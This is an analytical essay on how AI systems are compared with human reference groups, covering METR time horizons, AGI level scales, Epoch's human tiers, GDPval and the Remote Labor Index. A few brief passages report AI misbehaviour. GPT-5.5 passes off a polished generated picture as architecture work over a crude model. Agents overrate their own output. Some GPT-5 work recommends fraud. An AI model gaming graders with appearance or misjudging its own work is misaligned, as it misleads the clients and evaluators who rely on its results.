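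The same commenter suspected that Opus 4.5's very long horizon came from unexpected failures on short tasks. This is the more damaging objection, because failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which can move the crossing point to much longer tasks. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a slope of 0.45 gives 87% success on 15-minute tasks and a crossing point of 71 days. Reducing the slope to 0.40 lowers success on those tasks to 85% but moves the crossing point to 460,000 years. The shallower curve also gives about two percentage points more success at 16 hours, but that can hardly justify such a large change in the crossing point. The author acknowledges that Opus 4.5's intercept was slightly worse than those of earlier models and that almost all of the jump came from its slope.

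*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* raises a related problem with the 80% horizons. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty. Allowing for the variation would make 80% horizons about ten times shorter and would also change the slopes. The human curve would need the same adjustment before anyone could compare the two.

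The author concedes that leaving out failed attempts biases METR's task lengths, and therefore the crossing point, but sees value in reporting the crossing point alongside METR's own horizons.

### What has happened since

According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, METR's enlarged task collection of January 2026 raised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. If the slope of the model's success curve stayed the same, that 11% increase in the horizon would multiply the task length at which the curve crosses the human one by nearly eight. Without a new human success rate, though, any comparison is between AI results on the new tasks and human results on the old ones.

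Subject to that mismatch, the first forecast came true early. METR's initial time-horizon estimates for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. The ratio implies a slope of about 0.37, just below the contractors' 0.38, but the intercept is much higher. By the forecast's criterion, Opus 4.6 had therefore passed METR's human baseline at every realistic task length more than six months before the projected date of 2 September.

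On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that usually pulls a fitted slope towards zero. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to 4o4 AI's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of METR's note. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to about 12 hours. If its 80% horizon stayed near one hour, its slope would now be about 0.39. The human and AI curves would again have a crossing point, but at a length far beyond any real task.

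Correcting the slope of Opus 4.5 could matter much more. Its crossing point of 444 billion minutes came from data that predate the correction, and a slope steeper by just 0.02 would reduce it to years. The earlier objection also applies to Opus 4.6. Without its few failures on tasks under 15 minutes, its curve would be steeper and its human-relative horizon might be shorter.

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, none of which was longer than 30 hours. The human success rates are also set at a task length of 16 hours, so there is little evidence for either curve beyond that point.

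Since then, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues has extended the scale. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The fixed-threshold forecast, based on the 6.8-month trend, put a 40-hour horizon around mid-2028, about a year and a half too late. Cotra made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and a month later found that those about software engineering were also much too conservative.

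If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, we can estimate where GPT-6 Astra's curve would cross each of the three human curves. The ranges below assume that its slope is between 0.4, similar to Opus 4.5's, and 0.6, METR's earlier average.

| Assumed human success at 16 hours | Human success at 40 hours | Crossing point for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 15% | At least 10,000 hours |
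| 50% | 42% | About 80 to 200 hours |
| 80% | 78% | About 2 to 7 hours |

The crossing point with the middle human curve has moved from 36 minutes for Opus 4.5 to between two and five working weeks for GPT-6 Astra. The projection that AI would pass those people at every task length by the end of December hasn't come true, but GPT-6 Astra is ahead of them on almost anything METR could test. It is still less likely to succeed at a full day's work than people who succeed at 80% of 16-hour tasks. These estimates are rough because METR estimated the human times for its longest tasks and the human curves still come from the original collection.

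Results on everyday work are much less favourable to AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's 80% horizon with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For the leading models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

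Those figures rest on a fixed 80% threshold, though, and some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Finding the crossing point would require knowing how often OpenAI's and Google's own staff succeed at the same requests. Hong (2026) tried something closer to a human-relative test at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

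## How the reference group moves placements on AGI scales

The crossing point compares an AI system with a group's average success rate. Scales for artificial general intelligence (AGI) more often rank the system among people, so its level depends on who those people are. A system that translates French better than half of professional translators would outrank nearly all adults, because most adults don't speak French.

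### The Levels of AGI ladder

The scale that later proposals most often refer to comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, define five levels of performance above "No AI":

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
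| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Similarly, ARC Prize picks ARC-AGI-3's median player from among the people who finished the level.

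The ladder also distinguishes narrow systems from general ones. A narrow system reaches a level on one task or a small set of tasks, as the chess computer Deep Blue did at level 4. A general system has to reach the level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging on most others, so they rated them Emerging AGI overall.

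Competent AGI is a more demanding standard than its name suggests. The system has to match the median accountant at accounting, the median translator at translation, and so on for most kinds of mental work, which no single person can do. Morris and colleagues don't say what share of tasks would be enough, but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, since people aren't consistent across all tasks either.

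Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that comparing AI systems with skilled people makes practical sense because employers don't fill most jobs with people chosen at random. A law firm learns very little from an AI system beating a random adult at tax law.

"Levels of AGI" slips from one reference group to another when it rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Most people can't draw well, and the paper's definition calls for a comparison with those who can. Compared with working illustrators, a system that often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers might barely have reached Competent.

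### A percentile is not a success rate

As with the virologists, a system's percentile doesn't measure how often it succeeds. If most specialists solve 5% of a set of very hard problems and few solve more than 10%, a system that solves 12% rates as Expert. On easy tasks that the median person gets right 98% of the time, a system that succeeds 95% of the time rates below Competent.

A system's placement depends on both the median and the spread of human results. Suppose the median skilled adult succeeds 60% of the time and a system succeeds 65% of the time. The system is Expert if the 90th percentile of skilled adults is 64%, but only Competent if it is 85%.

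Ranking people also takes far more data than averaging them, because it requires a reliable success rate for each person. METR's 140 baseliners made about four attempts each. If all 140 had the same skill and a true success rate of 60%, about 18 would succeed on all four attempts by luck, and about 25 would succeed once or not at all. The observed 90th percentile would then be 100%, even though everyone's true rate was 60%. METR's contractors also attempted different tasks, so someone who happened to get easy ones could outrank a better engineer.

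With 100 attempts per person, the margin of error on each person's success rate would shrink to about ten percentage points either way. That might be enough to tell the median from the 90th percentile in the example above, but 100 attempts at four-hour tasks would take each person more than two months of full-time work.

Testing for the highest levels requires many people as well as many attempts. In a random panel of 100 skilled adults, there is a 37% chance that nobody belongs to the true top 1%, so a system could beat the whole panel without being Exceptional. The Superhuman level is even harder to test. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* criticises its criterion, "outperforms 100% of humans", as abstract and difficult to measure in practice.

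### One system under three standards

In a hypothetical example, adults skilled at a task have a median success rate of 60% and a 90th percentile of 85%. Adults in general, most of whom never learned the skill, have a median of 10%. An AI system succeeds in 65% of attempts. All these rates are based on enough attempts to rule out luck.

The system is Competent among skilled adults, meaning that it beats at least half of them. Its level among all adults depends on how many have the skill, assuming that nobody without the skill can match the system. If a fifth of adults have the skill, at most 10% of all adults do better than the system, so it is Expert. If only 2% have the skill, at most 1% do better, so it is Exceptional.

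| Standard | Placement of a system that succeeds 65% of the time |
|---|---|
| Fixed 80% rule | Fails |
| Skilled adults | Competent |
| Adults in general, a fifth of whom have the skill | At least Expert |
| Adults in general, 2% of whom have the skill | At least Exceptional |

A system places higher when compared with everyone than with only the people who have the skill, and the difference is larger for rarer skills. The choice of group hardly matters for skills that nearly all adults have, such as recognising a face or following a conversation.

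If the system improves to 82%, it passes the fixed rule but is still rated Competent relative to skilled adults. A system could also drop a level without getting any worse. For example, if new software raised the skilled adults' median to 70%, a system at 65% would go from Competent to Emerging.

One of Todd's readers objects to human-relative definitions because the standard depends on an arbitrary choice of tools and time. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools, including AI tools, and suggest deciding task by task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. This approach seems right, but it means the human standard rises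 as people's tools improve.

### DeepMind's 2026 sample of educated adults

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included several people who helped write the original ladder proposed a different reference group in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They want to test a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. People and AI systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. A system's position would be the percentage of people it outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition.

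Burnell and colleagues chose this group for two reasons. They want to capture the full range of human ability, which requires a broad sample. They also want to predict how systems will perform in real situations, which require knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through formal education.

Using the median high-school graduate as the reference group makes it much easier for an AI system to match humans on specialised knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, highly skilled people with or working towards PhDs in other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. The median graduate would presumably do no better, so a model would need to know only a little chemistry to match them.

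Excellent results in one faculty can't make up for poor results in another. A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties counts as having significant cognitive weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten as matching at least half the sample. This understates the standard, which most people would fail because a different half may fall below the median on each faculty. If the ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in 11.

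Burnell and colleagues also consider requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty. They prefer the 99th percentile because it is hard to put a margin of error on a maximum. They add that even a system at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample captures everything people can do.

### The "well-educated adult"

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) say in *A Definition of AGI* that human-level AI should match the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". They chose this standard to measure what they call human-level rather than "economy-level" AI. The tests cover abilities that educated individuals often have, so a system doesn't need the combined know-how of every profession. This removes the requirement in Competent AGI that no single person could meet.

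The framework divides intelligence into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists derived from a century of mental testing, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, which doesn't mean that GPT-5 outperformed 57% of adults. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly set fixed thresholds and treated them as what a well-educated adult could do, without testing a sample of such adults. To earn credit for a science subject, a model must score a 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take for college credit. The researchers note that a 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who sit the exam. Many graduates would struggle to score a 5 twenty years later. Hendrycks and colleagues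 concede that a score of 100% describes someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything tested, rather than anyone with a college degree.

Other thresholds look lenient. A model has to exceed 85% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but a majority vote of the test's best human annotators scored 94.9%. The threshold is also 85% for WinoGrande, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to, and a majority vote of crowd workers scored 94%. Votes usually beat individuals, so these figures don't prove that the thresholds are too low. But without scores from individual well-educated adults, nobody can tell whether a model that passes is at their level.

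Fixed thresholds have the advantage that anyone can apply them now. Burnell and colleagues' proposal requires new private tests and a large human sample, and they say good tests are especially scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking).

### Scales that mix reference groups

The OECD has nine five-level scales that compare AI with human abilities. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so the same level on two scales can mean different things. The OECD lists this among the problems it still has to fix. Many of the abilities have no formal test, so the scales rely on expert judgement for those.

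At the other extreme, *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* compares models with roughly the top fifth of 13- and 14-year-olds. Language models overtook these teenagers in 2023 and 2024 on every dimension where the comparison was possible, so even fairly old models look impressive against them.

### Human tiers on the Epoch Capabilities Index

One group has tried to place people and AI systems on a single scale using existing results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of them, then gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. Two models can therefore be compared even if they never took the same test.

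The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds people to this framework by treating each human group as another model. A "domain expert" has a PhD or professional expertise in the field of the test, and a "skilled generalist" has an advanced education in a different field. The lab then extends a straight line through the leading models' scores to estimate when those models passed each group.

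| Human tier | Estimated capability | Models reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same as the domain experts. GPT-5 scored 2.81, just below the 2.97 scored by a committee of domain experts.

These positions are based on very little human data, with only two to four scores for most groups. The top-performer tier depends on one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the best player on a geography benchmark. The skilled generalists' 40% on hard mathematics problems comes from a single computer science PhD student. Domain experts have two scores on GPQA Diamond, 81.2% from one set of PhD-level scientists and 69.7% from another. The projected date for overtaking top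 performers has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but that interval doesn't include the uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale.

The choice of benchmarks can also reverse the ranking of human groups. The lab removed eight benchmarks that people find easy and AI systems have historically found hard. With those benchmarks included, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts. Crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are rated as difficult on the index because models struggled with them, while the experts had mostly taken graduate science exams. When the lab assumed perfect scores for skilled generalists and experts on every test where average humans scored above 90%, most expert groups moved back above the average human.

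### Four abilities instead of one

In August 2026, the lab replaced the single scale with four, since models can be far ahead of people in one kind of ability and behind in another. The results differ accordingly:

| Ability | Leading models in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human tier |
| Agentic tasks, which take many steps | About level with skilled generalists |
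| Fluid intelligence, mostly abstract puzzles | Above average humans, below domain experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Below most people, but no current model had taken them |

If the trends continued, models would match the domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and surpass a committee of experts at agentic tasks by mid-2027. The fluid intelligence placement may already be out of date, because it predates GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

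AI models far outscore experts on some science tests. On a set of chemistry questions about hazardous knowledge, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The lab cautions that such tests mainly measure recall across a whole field, not the ability to do research. A chemist who has spent ten years on polymers may have forgotten most of the rest of chemistry.

The four scales solve one problem, but data are still scarce. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. To get a stable answer, the lab had to assume that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every ability, and that skilled generalists are at least as good as average people. The assumption is sensible, but it means the order of the human groups no longer comes from the data.

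Even then, ten runs of the calculation produced two different results. The table shows the result from six of them. In the other four, which fit the scores equally well, models were still below average humans in fluid intelligence but about to pass every human group at agentic tasks. An evaluator asking whether AI agents had reached expert level could get either answer from the same data.

Some people also changed tiers between the two versions. The Olympiad medallist's 90% on hard mathematics problems counted as a top performer's score in the first version and a domain expert's in the second. The label for an estimated 89.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, changed from "domain expert" to "high school top performer", so a model that scored 90% would have matched a different group in each version.

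### Does "domain expert" mean able to replace one?

A commenter on the lab's first version objected that in some sense its claims clearly couldn't be true, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The commenter thought the tier names obscured a more modest finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks.

Domenech, a research fellow at the lab, agreed that reaching a tier doesn't mean a model can replace the people in it. The original post had already warned that benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long stretches of repeated work. But Domenech also pointed out that the human scores come from experts who took these tests, with limited time, and did worse than the leading models. Reaching the domain-expert tier therefore shows that a model is at least as accurate as experts on that set of closed-ended questions.

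I think that defence works for the measurement but not for the label, which readers will naturally take as a description of someone's job.

This is especially true of the models at the top of the index. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked it by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now lead the index, but both were among the six models that fell short in Hong's test.

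Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from older ones rather than from people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. The first is a particular problem for human tiers, because a benchmark that separates two models well may be poor at telling an expert from a generalist.

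### The latest placements

Published placements lag well behind the models:

| Scale | Reference group | Latest placement |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Skilled adults | Competent AGI "not yet achieved" (September 2025 version) |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Well-educated adult | GPT-5 at 57% (October 2025) |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Adults with upper secondary education | Hypothetical systems only (March 2026) |
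| OECD indicators | Average people or experts, depending on the scale | AI as of November 2024 |
| Human tiers on the Epoch index | Several, from average humans to top performers | Different for each ability (August 2026) |

The Levels of AGI entry describes language models as of September 2023, even in the 2025 version. GPT-5's 57% is also a poor guide to current systems. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November. GPT-5 scores about 150 on that scale and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, about 130. Fable 5.2 is further ahead of GPT-5 than GPT-5 was of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it should be well past the domain-expert tier of the lab's first version. But its score isn't matched to a human tier, and the lab's first version used different units, so the score alone doesn't show whether Fable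 5.2 has reached the level of the top performers.

No one can yet calculate whether Fable 5.2 is a Competent AGI, because that would require an agreed list of cognitive tasks, a rule for how many of them a system must pass, and individual results from skilled adults on each task. Morris and colleagues left the list and the rule for others to settle.

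## Whether failing as often as experts counts as ability

An AI system reaches human parity when it succeeds as often as a reference group of people. Under the human-relative rule, GPT-5 can do software tasks of about four and a half hours because it matches METR's contractors at that length, even though both succeed only 36% of the time. This raises the question of whether human parity counts as ability when people in the reference group usually fail.

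### Why a fixed rate can fail everyone

The main argument for human parity is that a fixed success rate may be too high for anyone to meet. METR's success curve for its contractors drops below 80% on tasks longer than about eight minutes and below 95% on tasks longer than half a minute. An evaluator who required 95% would have to conclude that these professionals can't do a one-minute task.

METR's contractors had weak incentives, but people also fall short of fixed success rates on other tests. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) cites OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds. People succeed at about 73% of them, so a rule requiring 80% success would imply that people can't use computers.

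More motivated people would succeed more often, but if their success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below any fixed rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore argues that a requirement of 50% success at every task length might be impossible for both people and AI systems to meet.

The usual figures are also arbitrary, since nothing about four-hour software tasks makes 50% or 80% a better requirement than 65%.

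Faulty tasks can make even a perfect system miss a strict fixed pass mark, but they matter less when the system is compared with human experts, because the experts lose those marks too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of comparisons between people and AI, cites an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, have errors in their answers. If all of these errors cost marks, experts who know 90% of the answers would score about 84%, and a model that knows 93% would score about 87%, still ahead. The comparison is fair only if both lose the same marks. A model that had seen the faulty answer key during training could gain several points by repeating its mistakes.

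### Failures that people avoid at work

Ho considers comparing AI systems with METR's contractors but decides against it, because many of the contractors failed for reasons that METR considers irrelevant to AI. People can also fail in a study because they lack things they would have at work.

Nori and colleagues (2025), whose study Margondai and colleagues discuss, tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of them correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them use search engines or consult colleagues. A generalist with a baffling patient would normally do both, or refer the patient to a specialist. The 20% is a fair result for an unaided generalist on very unusual cases, but it greatly understates what a medical practice can do.

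The time limit can even reverse the result. On METR's machine learning research problems, the best AI agents in an early comparison scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. An evaluator at the time could have found the AI far ahead, level or far behind, depending on the time limit.

People also have some choice about what they attempt, and Witkin stresses that employees mostly work on tasks that they and their employers expect them to complete. Suppose a programmer can finish 45 of 100 assorted tasks and can usually tell which ones. If she accepts 50 and finishes 42, her success rate at work is 84%. A model that attempts all 100 and finishes 45 matches her in a study that assigns every task, but it would match her at work only if it could also tell which tasks to turn down.

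AI agents have trouble recognising that finished work is bad. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tested agents on freelance projects in 2026. Its paper *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the agents were usually too optimistic about their own output, and that adding a second agent to criticise each piece of work improved the results.

The best reply is that these problems call for measuring people better, not for a fixed rate. Evaluators could give people their normal tools and enough time, and let both people and AI systems decline tasks. They could then compare how many tasks each group accepted and how many of those it completed. This seems right in principle, but METR's existing human data weren't collected under those conditions.

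*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that imperfect human data are still better than a fixed threshold. But Claude Opus 4.5's crossing point depended so heavily on the assumed human success rate that the existing data are a poor basis for judging what a system can do today.

### Equal success rates with different failures

Suppose two people each succeed at 60% of tasks and their failures are independent. Both fail at 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the tasks, so at least one of them solves the other 84%. An AI system that also succeeds at 60% matches either person alone, but if its copies always fail at the same tasks, any number of them together still solve only 60%.

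GPT-5 was between these extremes, because METR's tasks near the model's 50% horizon split about evenly into ones it always solved, ones it never solved and ones with mixed results. If each attempt at the mixed tasks had an even chance of success, extra attempts would help much less than extra people:

| Number of attempts | Tasks solved by people who fail independently | Tasks solved by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
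| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% |

GPT-5 could never exceed 67%, however many attempts it made. Its real pattern may be a little less rigid, because METR usually runs each task six times, which is too few to distinguish "always" from "nearly always". A model with a 90% chance of success at a task would succeed in all six runs 53% of the time.

An AI tool that fails repeatedly can take up more of an expert's time than it saves. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated how much time an expert could save by letting a model try a task first. The expert checks each attempt, asks for another if it isn't good enough, and does the task themselves if the attempts keep failing. On average, an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check an attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per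 attempt, and its work was good enough 39% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues' formula gives every new attempt the same 39% chance of success. If the expert allows two attempts, the expected time is 333 minutes, 71 minutes less than the expert would take alone. But if GPT-5 always fails again after failing once, the expected time is 429 minutes, 25 minutes more than the expert would take alone. Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula understates the time saved, because an expert can improve the instructions after a failure and gets faster at checking. Better instructions would prevent some repeated failures, but probably not on work the model can't do.

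The objection also assumes that human failures are fairly independent, but there is little evidence for this. On ARC-AGI-2, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, yet at least one person solved essentially every task. If everyone had failed at the same tasks, more than a third of the tasks would have gone unsolved. This is only weak evidence of independence, though, because ARC Prize chose tasks that people had solved.

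In OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge, the expert consensus scored far above the median expert, so the experts can't all have made the same mistakes. But the consensus was still wrong often enough to suggest that their mistakes weren't completely independent. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* suggests that METR's contractors succeeded at different tasks from one another, as one would expect of engineers with different specialities.

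Some tasks are also harder for everyone. Suppose two people each have a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of a set and a 30% chance in the other half, so each averages 60%. Even if their luck on any given task is independent, together they solve an average of 75% of the tasks, compared with 84% if each had a 60% chance on every task. Human failures therefore overlap too, though probably less than those of identical copies of a model.

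A defender of human parity can reply that a single success rate was meant to describe only a single attempt. Someone who hires one professional or runs a model once has a 60% chance of success either way. Consistent failures can also help users learn which tasks to give the model. On the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 always completed, it was more reliable than a person with an even chance at each. Users can also combine different models, which may not share the same weaknesses.

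This reply supports the claim that a system matches human experts on one attempt, but not the claim that many copies of a system can replace many people. To establish the second claim, evaluators would have to compare teams, or at least publish how often each person and each system succeeded at every task.

### When the job needs a set success rate

An AI system that only matches people who usually fail may be no use to someone who needs the task done. Ho argues that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or more, giving self-driving cars as an example, but says the right figure is unclear. By his rough extrapolation from METR's curve, a system with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of less than a minute at 99%. The same method gives METR's contractors a 99% horizon of about one second, so either the method doesn't work at such high rates or these professionals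 are also too unreliable for many jobs.

A user can work out the required rate from what success and failure are worth. If a success gains *V* and an unnoticed failure costs *L*, using the system is worthwhile when its success rate *p* satisfies

*p* > *L* / (*V* + *L*)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the system has to succeed more than half the time to do more good than harm. If a failure does 19 times as much harm, the system has to succeed more than 95% of the time.

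The required success rate can be much lower when someone checks the work. Using Patwardhan and colleagues' average times, an expert who lets GPT-5 try a task once spends about 113 minutes running the model and checking its output. If the result is good, the expert avoids the 404 minutes the task would otherwise take. The expert therefore saves time on average if the model succeeds more than 28% of the time (113/404). A model that succeeds 40% of the time could be worth using for a task if an expert checks its work, even if a 90% success rate would be too low for the same task without checking.

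Neither calculation includes the human success rate. For this kind of decision, a fixed requirement is right, as long as it is based on how the system will be used and not on convention.

The human rate still matters when the user has to choose who does the work. Suppose a job ideally needs 95% reliability, but professionals succeed 45% of the time and an AI system succeeds 60% of the time. Neither is reliable enough, but if the job can't wait, the system is the better choice, provided its failures do no more harm than the professionals' failures.

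An AI system that fails as often as experts is not as good as they are if its failures are more serious. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks where it had lost to a professional. The experts rated about 3% of this work catastrophic, a category that included giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. A fair comparison would need the same ratings for the professionals' failures.

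### From tidy tasks to paid work

A system that matches people on a well-designed test may still do worse in a job. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, because they come with full instructions and software can score them automatically. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR also scored its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Witkin points out that in the original 2025 results, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

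People may also find messy tasks harder. Witkin doesn't give the contractors' success rate on the same half, so we can't tell from the 30% whether AI systems fell further behind. But at work, people usually have the advantage of knowing their colleagues, customers and past decisions, which they lack in a study. Ho uses his own emails as an example. A model can easily write a polite reply, but it lacks information about what he said in a conversation last week or which opportunities interest him.

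GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI launched in September 2025, comes closer to paid work by comparing AI systems' output with that of professionals. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For the 220 tasks in the public set, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled human and AI results, spending more than an hour on each comparison.

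Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model at launch. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, so, as Margondai and colleagues note, human experts still won most of the time.

Even a score of 50% would not have meant parity, because ties count as successes. If a model and a professional are equally good and tie in 20% of comparisons, each wins 40%, so the model scores 60%. In general, the score at parity is (1 + *t*)/2, where *t* is the share of ties.

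Two expert graders also agreed only 71% of the time. When GPT-5's work was rated below the professional's, a second rating put it ahead 23% of the time. Random disagreement pulls scores towards the middle, which makes a weaker model look closer to human parity than it is.

Presentation may have influenced the graders too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 48% for PowerPoint files but only 14% for plain text. The Decoder suspects that attractive layouts made up for weaker content. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so format may not fully explain the gap.

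GDPval's tasks are still more clearly defined than most jobs. Each model gets one attempt and can't ask questions or get feedback. When OpenAI shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length and left out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Professionals would presumably do worse too, but at work they could ask for the missing details.

GDPval also shows that matching an experienced professional's finished product can be harder than doing acceptable work. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, but the experts who rated those losses called only 29% of them bad or catastrophic. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If everything that won or tied was usable, GPT-5's work was fit for use on roughly four fifths of the tasks, although it matched or beat the professional's on only two fifths. The human-relative standard is therefore stricter here than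 a test of whether the work is usable, but it is more lenient on METR's longest tasks, where people often fail.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses longer and more varied work than GDPval. It has 240 freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Freelancers sold the researchers examples of their past work, along with the client's instructions and files. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9.

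Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority vote. The AI system succeeds if its work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it, so ties count in its favour, as in GDPval. But the evaluators know which work is the professional's, and they have at most 20 minutes per project. They took 11.4 minutes on average.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time at launch. This is hard to compare with GDPval's 71%, because nearly every AI result was a failure. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

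Scores have risen quickly:

| AI system | Share of projects completed | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | October 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | November 2026 |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2's score has a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 48% from sampling error alone, still far above the other models' scores.

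Better models explain only part of the progress. For its July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their work. It allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 on each project. This setup arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, since a freelancer would also use professional software and revise a draft.

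Some failures were hard to spot. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure. A client who only glanced at the results might also have overrated them.

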